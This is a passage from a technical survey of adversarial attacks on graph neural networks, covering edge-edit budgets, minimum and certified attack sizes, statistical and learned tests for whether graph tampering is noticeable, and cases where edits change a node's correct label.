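Deletion can be the stronger attack, though. If a node has one edge, deleting it removes the node's only neighbour, while adding another edge leaves the original neighbour as one of two. Reports of robustness at "5% of edges" should therefore specify whether the attacker could add edges, delete them or do both.

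### The smallest successful change for each node

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, object to fixing the budget in advance at all. Nodes differ in how many changes it takes to fool the model. If the budget is too small for a node, the attack fails and the tester learns only that the node needs more. If it is too large, the attack succeeds but makes unnecessary changes that could give it away. They therefore search for the smallest change that works for each target v:

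$$\rho_v = \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_0 \quad\text{such that the model misclassifies } v$$

where δ marks the edges of v that the attacker switches on or off.

MiBTack starts with a trial budget and looks for the most damaging change within it. If that change flips the model's prediction, the method lowers the budget; if not, it raises it. It repeats this until the budget settles at the point where the prediction just flips. The search allows edges to be partly present so that it can follow the model's gradient, then rounds each edge to present or absent to check whether the attack works.

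Zhang and colleagues applied the attack to 250 randomly chosen nodes in each of four graphs. On Cora, it needed 330 edge changes to make a standard graph convolutional network misclassify all 250, an average of 1.3 per node. The degree-plus-two rule would have allowed about six changes for a node with the average number of links. On Polblogs, the attack needed 1,961 changes, or 7.8 per node, which the researchers attribute to the graph's greater density.

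These averages give an estimate of how many nodes could be attacked at a given edge ratio. A 5% budget allows 263 changes on Cora, enough to attack about 200 papers, or 7% of the nodes, at 1.3 changes each. On Polblogs, it allows 835 changes, enough for about 106 blogs, or 9%, at 7.8 changes each. Attacking a blog takes six times as many changes as attacking a paper, but the two graphs look similarly vulnerable at the same edge ratio. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the sampled nodes are typical and that attacks on different nodes do not interfere with each other.

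The smallest change that a search finds is an upper bound on the true minimum. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the main part of their search with a simpler one that picks the best edge at each step, the total change on Cora rose from 330 to 385 for the same model and targets. The minimum also depends on the model. APPNP, a GNN that preserves more of each node's own features, usually required more changes than the standard network, perhaps because it relies less on the links.

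Lu and colleagues instead compute the exact robust radius, measured as a global budget. The smallest successful attack changes one more edge than the radius. Their program, Roblight, first treats every fragile edge as undecided and calculates upper and lower limits on the model's score for each class. If these limits show that the predicted class must score highest, no attack exists. If the graph closest to the original produces a different answer, the program has found an attack. Otherwise, it picks one undecided edge and repeats the process with that edge present and with it absent, subtracting one from the budget whenever the choice differs from the original graph.

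The experiment used Cora and a four-layer GNN that adds up the features of each node's neighbours. The graph was directed, and the attacker could only delete edges.

| Robust radius | Papers | Share of Cora |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one deletion changes the prediction) | 580 | 21% |
| 1 | 349 | 13% |
| 2 | 172 | 6% |
| 3 | 94 | 3% |
| 4 to 7 | 49 | 2% |
| No successful set of deletions | 1,447 | 53% |
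| No result within ten minutes | 17 | 0.6% |

These radii give the result at any fixed budget. With the 17 unresolved papers counted as failures, 78% of predictions withstand any single deletion, 65% withstand any two and 59% withstand any three. A test at only one of these budgets would not have shown that a few deletions can flip some predictions, while apparently no deletions can flip the rest.

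The 53% can be consistent with Zhang's result, in which 1.3 changes were enough on average, because Zhang's attacker could also add edges. Even if most papers are robust to every possible deletion, an attacker may still be able to get them misclassified easily with one or two additions. The two teams also attacked different models on differently prepared versions of the graph.

The radius uses only a global budget. Lu and colleagues tested local budgets separately, by checking whether a prediction holds under a given total limit and a given limit per node. For molecules and other small graphs, for example, they allowed five changes in total but no more than one or two at any node. Exact answers used to be hard to get for deeper models. Roblight settled 10,826 of 10,832 cases on Cora within five minutes each, across budgets of one, two, five and ten deletions, compared with 8,122 for an earlier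 program, GNNev. But the tests on larger graphs covered only deletions. Allowing additions on Cora would increase the number of fragile edges from a few thousand to several million.

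## Would anyone notice an altered graph?

Zügner and colleagues wrote that an unnoticeable change to a graph is hard to define, partly because people cannot compare a network of thousands of papers with its altered copy by eye, as they can with a photograph. They also pointed out that an attacker can make a pixel change fainter by lowering ε but cannot do the same with an edit to an edge. Jin and colleagues thought that limiting the number of edits was clearly insufficient and called for a better measure.

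Most researchers who address the problem use statistical tests. They compare a property of the clean and altered graphs, such as how many edges each node has, and count the change as unnoticeable if the graphs are similar enough in that property.

### People and drawings of graphs

No published study appears to have tested whether people can tell attacked graphs from clean ones. For images, *How Real Is Real?* (2024) sets out a test with at least 600 participants for each pairing of attack and model. Research on how people perceive graph drawings of any kind is still scarce, according to *Investigating Crossing Perception in 3D Graph Visualisation* (2025).

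The nearest evidence comes from *Visual Similarity Perception of Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Ballweg, Pohl and colleagues, 2017), a study of graphs in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. The researchers made 69 drawings, with six to nine nodes each, by adding one to three nodes and then one or two edges to one small graph. Twenty volunteers sorted the drawings into groups that looked similar. The groups depended mainly on the number of levels, the number of nodes on each level and the overall shape.

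Adding an edge between existing nodes can leave all of these unchanged, so people may see the two graphs as much the same. But the volunteers were sorting drawings by similarity, and someone can notice an extra edge and still group the two drawings together. The result is also weak evidence about Cora, which has about 300 times as many nodes as the largest of these drawings. *Same Stats, Different Graphs* (2019) warns that as graphs get larger, some drawing methods may hide the differences between them.

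*The Perception of Stress in Graph Drawings* (2024) mentions a study by Soni and colleagues of just-noticeable differences in density, the share of node pairs joined by an edge. A density threshold would not restrict attackers much, because they could keep density unchanged by adding as many edges as they delete.

### Nettack's test on node degrees

In many real networks, most nodes have few edges and a few nodes have very many. The share of nodes with degree x is often roughly proportional to x^(−α) for some constant α, a pattern called a power law. Zügner and colleagues consider this distribution the most prominent feature of a graph's structure, so they require Nettack to preserve it.

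The test begins with a list D_G of the degrees in the clean graph G, leaving out nodes with fewer than d_min edges. It estimates the constant from that list:

$$\alpha_G \approx 1 + |D_G|\left[\sum_{d_i\in D_G}\log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\right]^{-1}$$

It does the same for the altered graph G′, and again for the two lists combined. Next it calculates how probable each list is under its fitted power law. Writing log L for the logarithm of that probability, the test statistic is

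$$\Lambda = 2\big[\log L(D_G)+\log L(D_{G'})\big]-2\log L(D_G\cup D_{G'})$$

If the two graphs have similar degrees, a single power law fits their combined list of degrees almost as well as separate power laws fit each list, and Λ is close to zero. Nettack makes an edit only if Λ stays below about 0.004.

This threshold, 0.004, is much lower than the conventional 3.84. When two large samples come from the same power law, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time with a threshold of 3.84 and about 95% of the time with 0.004. Zügner and colleagues reasoned that someone checking for tampering would rather investigate many false alarms than miss an attack.

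The test is less strict than the 95% figure implies, because that figure applies to two independent samples, and the altered graph is an edited copy of the clean one. Five edits to the links of one paper in Cora-ML change the degrees of six papers and leave the other 2,804 unchanged. Nettack still succeeded under the constraint in experiments by Zügner and colleagues. Without it, the degrees drifted further from the original power law as the number of edits grew.

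Nettack may also delete any word from a paper's description, but it may add only words that are sufficiently associated with the ones already there, based on which words occur together in the clean data. Without this restriction, one of the words it changed most often in papers on neural networks was "david", which none of those papers had contained. With the restriction, it often changed words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian" instead.

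The degree test is still in use. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) uses Nettack and a related attack, Metattack, and describes the test as a way to keep changes unnoticeable to detection mechanisms.

### Tests on clustering and homophily

Later researchers adopted the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which does not assume a power law. For any property of a node, let F(x) be the share of nodes in the clean graph with a value of at most x, and F′(x) the same share in the altered graph. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

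$$D = \max_x |F(x)-F'(x)|$$

*On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Hussain and colleagues applied this test to degrees and clustering coefficients. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked. For example, a node with four neighbours has six such pairs, and if two of them are linked, the coefficient is 2/6, or 1/3. Linking the node to a fifth neighbour that has no links to the others raises the number of pairs to ten and lowers the coefficient to 2/10.

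The KS test can miss a large number of edits. Cora has 2,708 papers, so D has to exceed about 0.037 to be significant at the usual 5% level. For degrees, about 100 more papers must lie above some particular degree in one graph than in the other. Suppose an attacker uses a 5% budget to add 263 edges, giving one new edge to each of 526 papers. If those papers are spread evenly over six starting degrees, only about 88 of them rise above any one degree, and the test finds no significant difference.

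Homophily is the tendency of similar nodes to link to each other. Chen, Yang and colleagues measure it for a node u by comparing its features X_u with a weighted sum of its neighbours' features, as they explain in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022):

$$h_u = \cos\Big(X_u,\ \sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\Big)$$

Here N(u) is the set of u's neighbours and d is a node's degree. h_u is 0 if a paper shares no words with any of its neighbours, and 1 if their combined words occur in the same proportions as its own. The definition uses features instead of labels because an attacker does not know all the labels.

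Chen and colleagues proposed the measure because of a weakness in node injection attacks. An attacker who can choose a fake node's features tends to make them less and less like those of the nodes it links to, since this does more damage. A simple defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes then removes the fake ones. They therefore call an attack homophily-unnoticeable only if

$$m(\mathcal{H}_G,\mathcal{H}_{G'}) \le \Delta_{\mathcal H}$$

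where H is the distribution of h_u over the nodes, m is any distance between distributions and Δ_H is the largest shift allowed. In their experiments they did not enforce this limit strictly. They rewarded the attack for keeping fake nodes similar to their neighbours, and treated getting past a defence based on homophily as approximate evidence that the attack had met the condition.

Attacks that preserved homophily did far more damage to such defences. On the clean version of Cora, the best of these defences was 86% accurate. Five ordinary injection attacks lowered this only to about 83%, but the same attacks with the homophily term lowered it to between 42% and 57%. The most robust defences tested were still 75% to 79% accurate. The homophily term made the attacks slightly weaker against models with no defence.

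The constraint matters less when the attacker cannot set the added nodes' features. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tested attacks that could only add existing users with their real features, and found that they did not significantly lower homophily. For some models, homophily even rose with larger budgets.

All these tests compare the altered graph with the clean one. An administrator who had the clean graph could find every changed edge by subtracting one adjacency matrix from the other. Without it, the administrator cannot run the tests as defined. Passing the tests therefore shows that an altered graph resembles the original in certain respects, but not that the change is undetectable.

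### Rewiring a graph without changing any degree

An attacker can rewire a graph extensively without changing any node's degree. If the attacker replaces two edges, a–b and c–d, with a–d and c–b, each of the four nodes loses one edge and gains one. Repeating this with other pairs can replace nearly every edge in Cora, for an edge ratio close to 200%, while Nettack's Λ and the KS statistic for degrees both stay at exactly zero. A 5% budget allows 65 such swaps.

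A single swap can also change a graph's overall shape. If a graph consists of two separate triangles, a–b–c and d–e–f, replacing edges a–b and d–e with a–e and b–d turns it into one ring of six nodes. Every node still has two edges, but the graph is now connected and every node's clustering coefficient has fallen from 1 to 0.

A clustering test would detect that change but would miss others. Suppose two papers on different topics exchange all their links. The network keeps the same shape, with the two papers in each other's places, so the distributions of degrees and clustering coefficients don't change. Homophily would probably fall for these two papers, but two values out of 2,708 hardly affect a distribution. Yet the exchange may change which topic is most likely for each paper, and Gosch and colleagues tested whether edits do this.

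Comparing more summary statistics does not necessarily reveal how graphs differ. In *Same Stats, Different Graphs*, which has the same title as the later 2019 paper, Chen, Soni and colleagues (2018) drew four graphs that each have 12 nodes, 21 edges, ten triangles, a shortest cycle of three edges and an overall clustering coefficient of 0.5. One of the four is disconnected, another could be disconnected by removing a single node, and the other two would stay connected after losing any one node.

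### How easily attacks pass the tests

Jo and colleagues measured how much these weaknesses matter in practice, using four tests on Cora: Nettack's degree test and the KS tests on degrees, clustering coefficients and homophily. They compared a standard attack with versions that each took one test into account, at edge ratios from 4% to 20%, and recorded the test score and the attacked model's accuracy.

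The scores fell by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four tests. The attacks lost at most two percentage points of their effect on accuracy, and against two of the tests they became slightly more effective. So these tests barely constrain an attacker who knows which one the defender uses.

The tests were also insensitive to small attacks. Scores stayed near zero until the added edges reached 5% to 12% of the original number, depending on the test. No test showed a difference at the 5% significance level until that share exceeded 10%, or more than 528 added edges on Cora.

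That last result may not fully apply to Nettack's test. Jo and colleagues used the conventional significance level, whereas Zügner and colleagues set their threshold at 0.004, almost a thousand times lower. A score that looks close to zero on a plot of the results could still exceed 0.004. Even the lower threshold would not detect edge swaps, because their score is exactly zero.

### A learned measure of noticeability

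Jo and colleagues developed HideNSeek, which scores individual edges instead of comparing summaries of whole graphs. Its main component, LEO, estimates how likely each edge is to belong to the original graph. It combines estimates from a GNN applied to the altered graph, a GNN applied to a new set of links that the model infers, and the similarity of the edge's two nodes.

LEO learns from the altered graph without labels showing which edges the attacker added. It uses existing edges as examples of genuine links and randomly chosen unlinked pairs as examples of false ones. Since some existing edges come from the attack, each round of training leaves out the edges that currently look least plausible.

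HideNSeek then measures how well LEO's scores separate original edges from added ones, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen original edge scores higher than a randomly chosen added edge, so a higher value means a more noticeable attack. It is 0.5 if LEO does no better than chance and 1 if LEO separates the two kinds of edges perfectly.

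The researchers tested LEO on three citation networks, a social network of LastFM users in Asia, and two networks of Wikipedia pages, about chameleons and squirrels. They used five attacks, usually at 10% of the edges, and compared LEO with eleven other ways of scoring edges. LEO was best in 23 of the 28 combinations of graph and attack that they could run. Three of its five losses came against the same attack, PGD, which uses the model's gradient to choose edges:

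| Graph | LEO's AUROC against PGD | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.874 | 0.809 (feature similarity) |
| Citeseer | 0.931 | 0.882 (feature similarity) |
| Cora-ML | 0.930 | 0.881 (matrix approximation) |
| LastFM Asia | 0.853 | 0.896 (homophily) |
| Chameleon | 0.880 | 0.943 (degree) |
| Squirrel | 0.926 | 0.955 (clustering) |

The simple properties behind the older tests can thus help a model judge individual edges, but how much they help varies greatly with the attack. On LastFM Asia, the method based on degrees had an AUROC of 0.928 against an attack that links nodes of low centrality, but only 0.252 against PGD, far worse than chance. LEO was more consistent, with AUROCs between 0.853 and 0.976 across all the combinations.

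HideNSeek was also harder to evade than the four older tests on all six graphs. On LastFM Asia, an attacker doing the same damage could remove a share of its score that was 85% smaller than for the best older test. An attack designed around LEO's internal workings might reduce the score further, as with the learned distances for images. Results from five attacks and six graphs don't establish how LEO would perform against a new attack or on a very different kind of network.

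Jo and colleagues also report that HideNSeek gives a considerable score at an edge ratio of only 2%, where the older tests mostly give scores near zero. This comparison favours HideNSeek partly because its score is an AUROC, which does not depend on how many edges the attacker added and is 0.5 even for random guessing. HideNSeek has no threshold above which a graph counts as altered, and calculating it requires the clean graph. It is also undefined for an attack that only deletes edges, because there are no added edges to score.

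A defender without the clean graph can still use LEO to rank edges by suspicion. Removing the most suspicious edges improved the accuracy of several GNNs on attacked graphs. Finding the attacker's edges by hand would be harder than an AUROC near 0.9 suggests, because genuine edges are far more common than added ones. Suppose an attacker increases the number of edges in Cora by 2%, adding 106, and a defender sets a cut-off that flags 80% of the added edges and 20% of the original ones. The defender would have to check about 1,140 edges to find 85 added by the attacker, or about 7% of those checked.

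## When an edge change alters the correct answer

The degree, clustering and homophily tests check whether an altered graph resembles the original, but not whether the attacked node still has the same correct label. Gosch and colleagues argue that under the usual budgets it often doesn't. Their argument has four steps:

1. An adversarial example must keep its true label. If the correct answer changes with the input, a model that changes its answer has made no mistake.
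2. A node's correct label can depend on its edges, and most nodes have few. The average paper in Cora has 3.9 links, about 3.2 of them to papers on the same topic.
3. The usual budgets, such as Nettack's degree-plus-two rule or 5% of all edges, let an attacker delete all of a typical node's edges and add others.
4. The perturbation set therefore contains graphs in which the node's correct label has changed. A robustness test still expects the old label, so it penalises models that respond correctly to the change.

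The first step is a matter of definition and the third is arithmetic, but the second is open to dispute because it depends on what makes a label correct and on how much the edges matter compared with the node's own features. The team tested this step on artificial graphs because no oracle exists for real citation networks.

### Artificial graphs with a known best answer

The contextual stochastic block model generates random graphs whose nodes belong to two classes. A coin toss decides each new node's class. The node's features come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on that class's average. The node then links to each existing node with probability p if they share a class and with a lower probability q if they don't.

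Gosch's team used 1,000 nodes with 21 features each, and set p to 0.63% and q to 0.15% to match the average numbers of links within and between classes in Cora. They varied K, the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations. The features give almost no information about a node's class when K is close to zero, and nearly always identify it when K is 5.

Because the process that generates the graphs is known, one can calculate the probability of each class from a node's features, its edges and the other nodes' labels. The Bayes-optimal rule chooses the more probable class, and no other rule is right more often on these graphs. It can serve as the reference classifier because it identifies the class that the evidence favours after any edit. It still misclassifies nodes that belong to the less probable class, and at K = 1 it is right for 91.7% of nodes.

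Let f be the model under test, g the reference classifier, G the clean graph and G̃ an altered graph in the perturbation set. If f and g agree on node v in the clean graph, then G̃ is

$$\text{adversarial if}\quad g(\tilde G)_v = g(G)_v \ \text{ and }\ f(\tilde G)_v \neq g(G)_v$$

$$\text{over-robust if}\quad g(\tilde G)_v \neq g(G)_v \ \text{ and }\ f(\tilde G)_v = g(G)_v$$

On an adversarial example the model changes its answer when it shouldn't, whereas on an over-robust example it keeps its answer when the correct one has changed. Over-robust examples are the graph counterpart of the invariance-based images described earlier. A model that gives every node the same label has no adversarial examples, but it has an over-robust example wherever an allowed edit changes the correct label of a node it had classified correctly.

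### One node worked by hand

Suppose a node has s links to its own class and d links to the other, and the two classes are equally large. The logarithm of the odds in favour of its own class is then

$$\text{feature term} + (s-d)\,\log\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

With the values of p and q above, the logarithm on the right is about 1.44. Deleting a link to the node's own class or adding one to the other class lowers the total by this amount, which divides the odds by about 4.2. Gosch and colleagues prove that these two edits are equally effective and that no other single edit does more to change the reference label.

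At K = 1, the features of an average node contribute 0.5 to the log-odds. If the node has three links to its own class and one to the other, its log-odds start at 0.5 + 2 × 1.44 = 3.38.

| Edits | s − d | Log-odds | Probability of the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.38 | 97% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.94 | 87% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | −1 | −0.94 | 28% |

The reference label changes at the third edit, but Nettack's rule would allow six. If a model changes its answer after one edit, the altered graph is a true adversarial example. If it keeps its answer through four edits, it is correct for the first two and over-robust for the last two. The same perturbation set can therefore contain both adversarial examples and examples of over-robustness.

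More informative features make the label harder to change. At K = 4, the average feature term is 8, and changing the same node's label would take eight edits, two more than the rule allows.

### How often the label changes

For each value of K, the team generated ten graphs and added 1,000 test nodes to each, one at a time. They linked each test node to a fixed number of nodes from the other class and checked whether the reference label had changed.

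| K | Reference accuracy, features only | Reference accuracy, features and edges | Label changed, 1 edit | 3 edits | Edits equal to degree | Degree plus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 89.7% | 14.3% | 58.5% | 75.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
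| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

At K = 1, Nettack's budget is enough to change the correct label of almost every node, and a single edit can change it for about one in eleven. At K = 5, this almost never happens because the features alone determine the class.

The percentages are the share of nodes for which at least one graph within the budget changes the label, not the share of all graphs within the budget that do so. About half of the possible new links lead to the node's own class and strengthen its label. For the node in the hand-worked example, six random edits would change the reference label only about 11% of the time. But attackers don't choose edits at random, and the links that push a model towards the other class often also make that class more probable.

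### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

To measure over-robustness, the team counted how many edits each prediction withstood, divided by the node's degree and averaged over the nodes. Call this average R(f). They then calculated R(f, g), which counts only the edits withstood before the reference label changes. The over-robust share is

$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

If a model keeps the same prediction through four edits at the node above, but only the first two preserve the correct label, half of its measured robustness there is over-robustness.

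The table shows this share at K = 0.5, with a budget equal to each node's degree. The weak attack links a node to the members of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. GR-BCD chooses edges using the gradient of the model under attack.

| Model | Test accuracy | Weak attack | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores edges | 57.2% | 35.6% | 26.4% | not applicable |
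| Graph convolutional network | 71.5% | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| The same with label propagation | 86.1% | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% |

The often-quoted over-robustness figure of 30.3% for a graph convolutional network thus comes from a weak attack. A stronger attack needs fewer edits to change the prediction, so it more often succeeds before the correct label changes, and the measured over-robustness is lower.

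The network that ignores edges would get a perfect score in a conventional robustness test, since no edge edit can change its predictions. But it classifies only 57.2% of the nodes correctly, and over a third of its robustness to the weak attack is over-robustness.

Label propagation spreads known labels along edges, so it makes a model more responsive to a node's neighbours. Adding it reduced over-robustness and raised accuracy by almost 15 percentage points. The reference classifier reached 90.3% at this K, so the plain network apparently used the edges poorly. Some of the 30.3% may therefore reflect how badly this network had learned the task, and a better-trained one might have a smaller share.

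The team also compared rankings of models with and without the correction for changed labels. Under strong attacks such as Nettack and GR-BCD, the two rankings agreed, except that models with nearly equal scores sometimes swapped places. Under DICE, which here added random links to the other class, the correction changed the ranking a lot. Label propagation used on its own looked like the least robust method by a wide margin before the correction, but was the most robust for K up to 0.5 after it. A strong attack can therefore rank models on the same data fairly well even if the budget is too large, although the scores may still include some over-robustness.

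On artificial graphs with power-law degrees, requiring the attack to pass Nettack's degree test barely changed the measured over-robustness.

Limiting the perturbation set to changes that preserve the correct label also affects a long-running debate about whether models must lose accuracy to become robust. Gosch's team proved that this trade-off is not necessary when classifying a newly added node. The Bayes-optimal rule has the highest possible accuracy, and when it is also the reference, it has no adversarial or over-robust examples by definition. The proof does not show that a GNN can learn this rule. If the set still includes changes that alter the correct label, however, a model that gives the same prediction across the whole set will get some of those cases wrong.

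### From artificial graphs to Cora-ML

On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues added links from a paper to papers on one other topic until a graph convolutional network changed its prediction. For papers that started with a single link, the median number of links added without changing the prediction was more than ten. On the artificial graphs with K up to 3, however, changing a node's reference label took, on average, no more edits than the node had edges. The team therefore conjectures that the most robust predictions on Cora-ML are over-robust.

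Experiments with label propagation give the conjecture some support. Used alone, label propagation generally changed its prediction after fewer than half as many added links as the graph convolutional network, although its accuracy was only slightly lower (84.0% compared with 87.1%). Adding it to the network made predictions much less robust and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 86.7%. Much of the network's robustness was evidently unnecessary for classifying papers correctly in the unaltered graph, but that doesn't prove that its unchanged predictions on the altered graphs were wrong.

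Other explanations are possible. If a paper's abstract makes its topic obvious, a model should keep its prediction however many links an attacker adds, just as the reference classifier usually does at K = 5. The attack was also weak, because it chose papers with similar features, and a stronger one would probably have needed fewer links. Without a reference classifier for Cora-ML, we can't tell how many of those ten links a model should withstand.

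A deeper objection is that the reference classifier, the Bayes-optimal rule, assumes every edge came from the recipe that generated the graph, and the attacker's edges did not. Suppose a spammer adds links to six honest users. The spammer is still a spammer, so a model is right to ignore the new links. But if a hacker takes over an honest account and links it to spammers, the account's correct label has changed, and a model should change its answer. Gosch and colleagues suggest label propagation as a defence in cases like the second.

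The count of edits is the same whether the edges help determine the correct label or are only clues that an attacker can fake. Whether a classifier is wrong to keep the old label after an edit depends on who controls the edges and what they are evidence of. The results for synthetic graphs are therefore more relevant to the first case than to the second.

### What later papers did with the idea

In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), Gosch and colleagues developed an attack that obeys both a global and a local budget. They acknowledge that there is no clear strategy for choosing the best local budget. Their earlier method requires knowing how the data arose, which is not known in most real applications, so they leave the choice to experts in each field.

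*AHSG* (2024) uses the reference classifier to compare attacks on graphs generated from the block model. It counts the nodes for which this Bayes-optimal rule gives the same correct answer before and after an attack. The rule was 92.4% accurate on the clean graphs. Of the attacks compared, AHSG changed the rule's answers least and did the most damage to the models. This suggests that an attack can be strong without changing many correct labels. However, the label check applies only to artificial graphs, so it cannot confirm that the attack preserves labels on a real network.

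Other recent work still counts edits. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) defines the budget as the number of links an attacker may flip. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) attacks graphs whose nodes contain text and limits changes to both the edges and the text. It argues that the attack is stealthy because a small edge ratio and small changes in the text's meaning guarantee a small change in the graph's overall homophily.

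That guarantee concerns the graph as a whole, so it does not rule out a change in one node's correct label. Gosch and colleagues also argue informally that homophily can stay about the same even at the attacked node if the attacker picks nodes from the other class with similar features.

### Tasks whose answer can be recomputed

For some tasks, a tester can calculate the correct answer after every edit, so they need no reference classifier. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) calls a perturbation set sound if the correct answer is provably known for every input in it.

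One of their tasks is satisfiability. A formula such as "(a or b or not c) and (a or c)" consists of clauses, and the items in each clause are called literals. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. NeuroSAT, the GNN they attacked, represents a formula as a graph with an edge between each literal and every clause that contains it. Adding a literal to a clause or removing one therefore adds or removes an edge, so a budget of 5% of the literals is an edge ratio of 5%.

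The example formula is satisfiable because setting a to true makes both clauses true. An attacker can delete "b" and "not c" from the first clause without affecting this solution. A satisfiable formula stays satisfiable as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that the known solution makes true. Deleting literals from an unsatisfiable formula can only make its clauses harder to satisfy, so the answer stays "no" as long as no clause becomes empty. Adding clauses doesn't change that answer either.

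NeuroSAT classified 89% of clean test formulas with 10 to 40 variables correctly, but only 50% under attack. The attacks could change 5% of the literals or, for some unsatisfiable formulas, add 25% more clauses. Satisfiable formulas were more vulnerable. Changing 0.2% of their literals brought accuracy on them below half, while random changes had almost no effect. None of these errors can be due to a changed label. Further training on attacked formulas raised accuracy under attack only to 54%.

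Soundness also changes what the budget means. An altered formula, unlike an altered photograph, is still a valid problem however much it differs from the original. Geisler and colleagues therefore treat the budget as a measure of how far the test problems are from the training problems.

The correct answer may even change, provided that the tester can work out the new one. In the travelling salesperson problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The attack adds a city Z, placed so that the detour to it that adds the least distance is between P and Q, two neighbouring stops on the known best route. Any route through all the cities is a route through the old ones plus a detour to Z. The old part cannot be shorter than the best old route, and no detour adds less distance than the one between P and Q, so inserting Z there gives the new best route. Adding five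 cities was enough to make one neural solver's routes more than 2% longer than the best.

In *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023) attacked GNNs that count small patterns in a graph, such as triangles. Adding an edge creates one triangle for every neighbour its two ends share, so finding the new count only requires checking nearby nodes. A similar local recount works for other small patterns.

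The team tested two designs, PPGN and I²-GNN, on random graphs of 30 nodes, with budgets from 1% to 25% of the average number of edges. An attack succeeded if the model's rounded count was right before the edits and wrong afterwards, and the error more than doubled. The table gives the success rate, averaged over these budgets, for three perturbation sets: all graphs within the budget, those with an unchanged count, and those that keep exactly the same patterns.

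| Model and pattern | Any edit | Same count | Same patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN, rings of four nodes | 95% | 92% | 85% |
| I²-GNN, rings of four nodes | 88% | 76% | 66% |
| PPGN, triangles | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| I²-GNN, triangles | 20% | 0% | 0% |

In the first column, a model can fail either by changing its answer wrongly or by keeping an answer that has become wrong. Only the first kind of failure is possible when the count stays the same. For rings, most attacks still succeeded under that restriction, so these models are fragile even when the count doesn't change. For triangles, I²-GNN failed only when the edits changed the count.

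In these tasks the correct answer after an edit is certain, but the tasks are less realistic. A short exact algorithm can count triangles, so nobody needs a GNN for that alone, although Campi and colleagues note that counting patterns helps with tasks such as predicting the properties of molecules. Satisfiability and route planning have more practical uses, but the sound edits cover only changes whose effect follows from a known solution. Geisler and colleagues also worked mostly with randomly generated problems, and their extra training improved accuracy slightly on one outside collection of formulas but not on another.

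The graph itself also determines the answers to these problems, whereas it only provides evidence about a paper's topic or an account's honesty.

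## Putting the three measures on one scale

Pixel budgets, point distances and edge counts have different units. The simplest way to remove the units is to divide each change by the size of the clean input. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools an image classifier, measured robustness this way and reported that a change 1,000 times smaller than the image was enough to fool the best networks of the time. Dividing also removes the effect of resolution, because enlarging a picture and its perturbation multiplies the size of both by the same factor.

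### Relative size

Take a 32×32 colour picture whose values average 0.45 and have a root mean square (the square root of the average squared value) of 0.5. Suppose an attacker changes every value by 8/255. On Cora, suppose an attacker makes the 263 changes that a budget of 5% of edges allows. Every entry of the adjacency matrix is 0 or 1, so for any finite p above zero the relative change is

$$\frac{\|A'-A\|_p}{\|A\|_p} = \left(\frac{263}{5278}\right)^{1/p} \approx 0.05^{1/p}$$

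| Measure | Image, 8/255 | Cora, 5% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Relative ℓ1 change | 7% | 5% |
| Relative ℓ2 change | 6% | 22% |
| Share of entries changed | up to 100% | 0.007% |
| Largest single change, as a share of the range | 3% | 100% |

The image change is larger by the first and third measures, and the graph change is larger by the other two. An edge edit always moves an entry across its whole range, and norms with a higher p give more weight to large changes. The image change is the same everywhere, so its relative size hardly depends on p. Which budget counts as larger therefore depends on the choice of p, and nothing about photographs or citations makes one value of p correct.

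The ratio also depends on what zero stands for. We could store Cora with a 0 for every edge and a 1 for every unlinked pair without losing information. The matrix would contain 3.66 million ones instead of 5,278, and the same 263 edits would be a relative ℓ2 change of 0.85% instead of 22%. Similarly, a budget of 8/255 is 31% of a dark photograph's root mean square of 0.1, but only about 3% of its negative's.

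Point sets have the same problem. Moving each point of the earlier 1,024-point sphere outward by 0.01 is a relative change of 1% if the sphere is centred on the origin, but only 0.1% if its centre is ten units away. Measuring positions from the object's own centre fixes this, but photographs and graphs have no equally natural zero.

### Counting the allowed inputs

The number of inputs in the perturbation set has no units either. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take at most 17 levels (its own, eight above and eight below), so the set contains at most 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images. On Cora, 263 changes can produce about 10¹²⁰² graphs.

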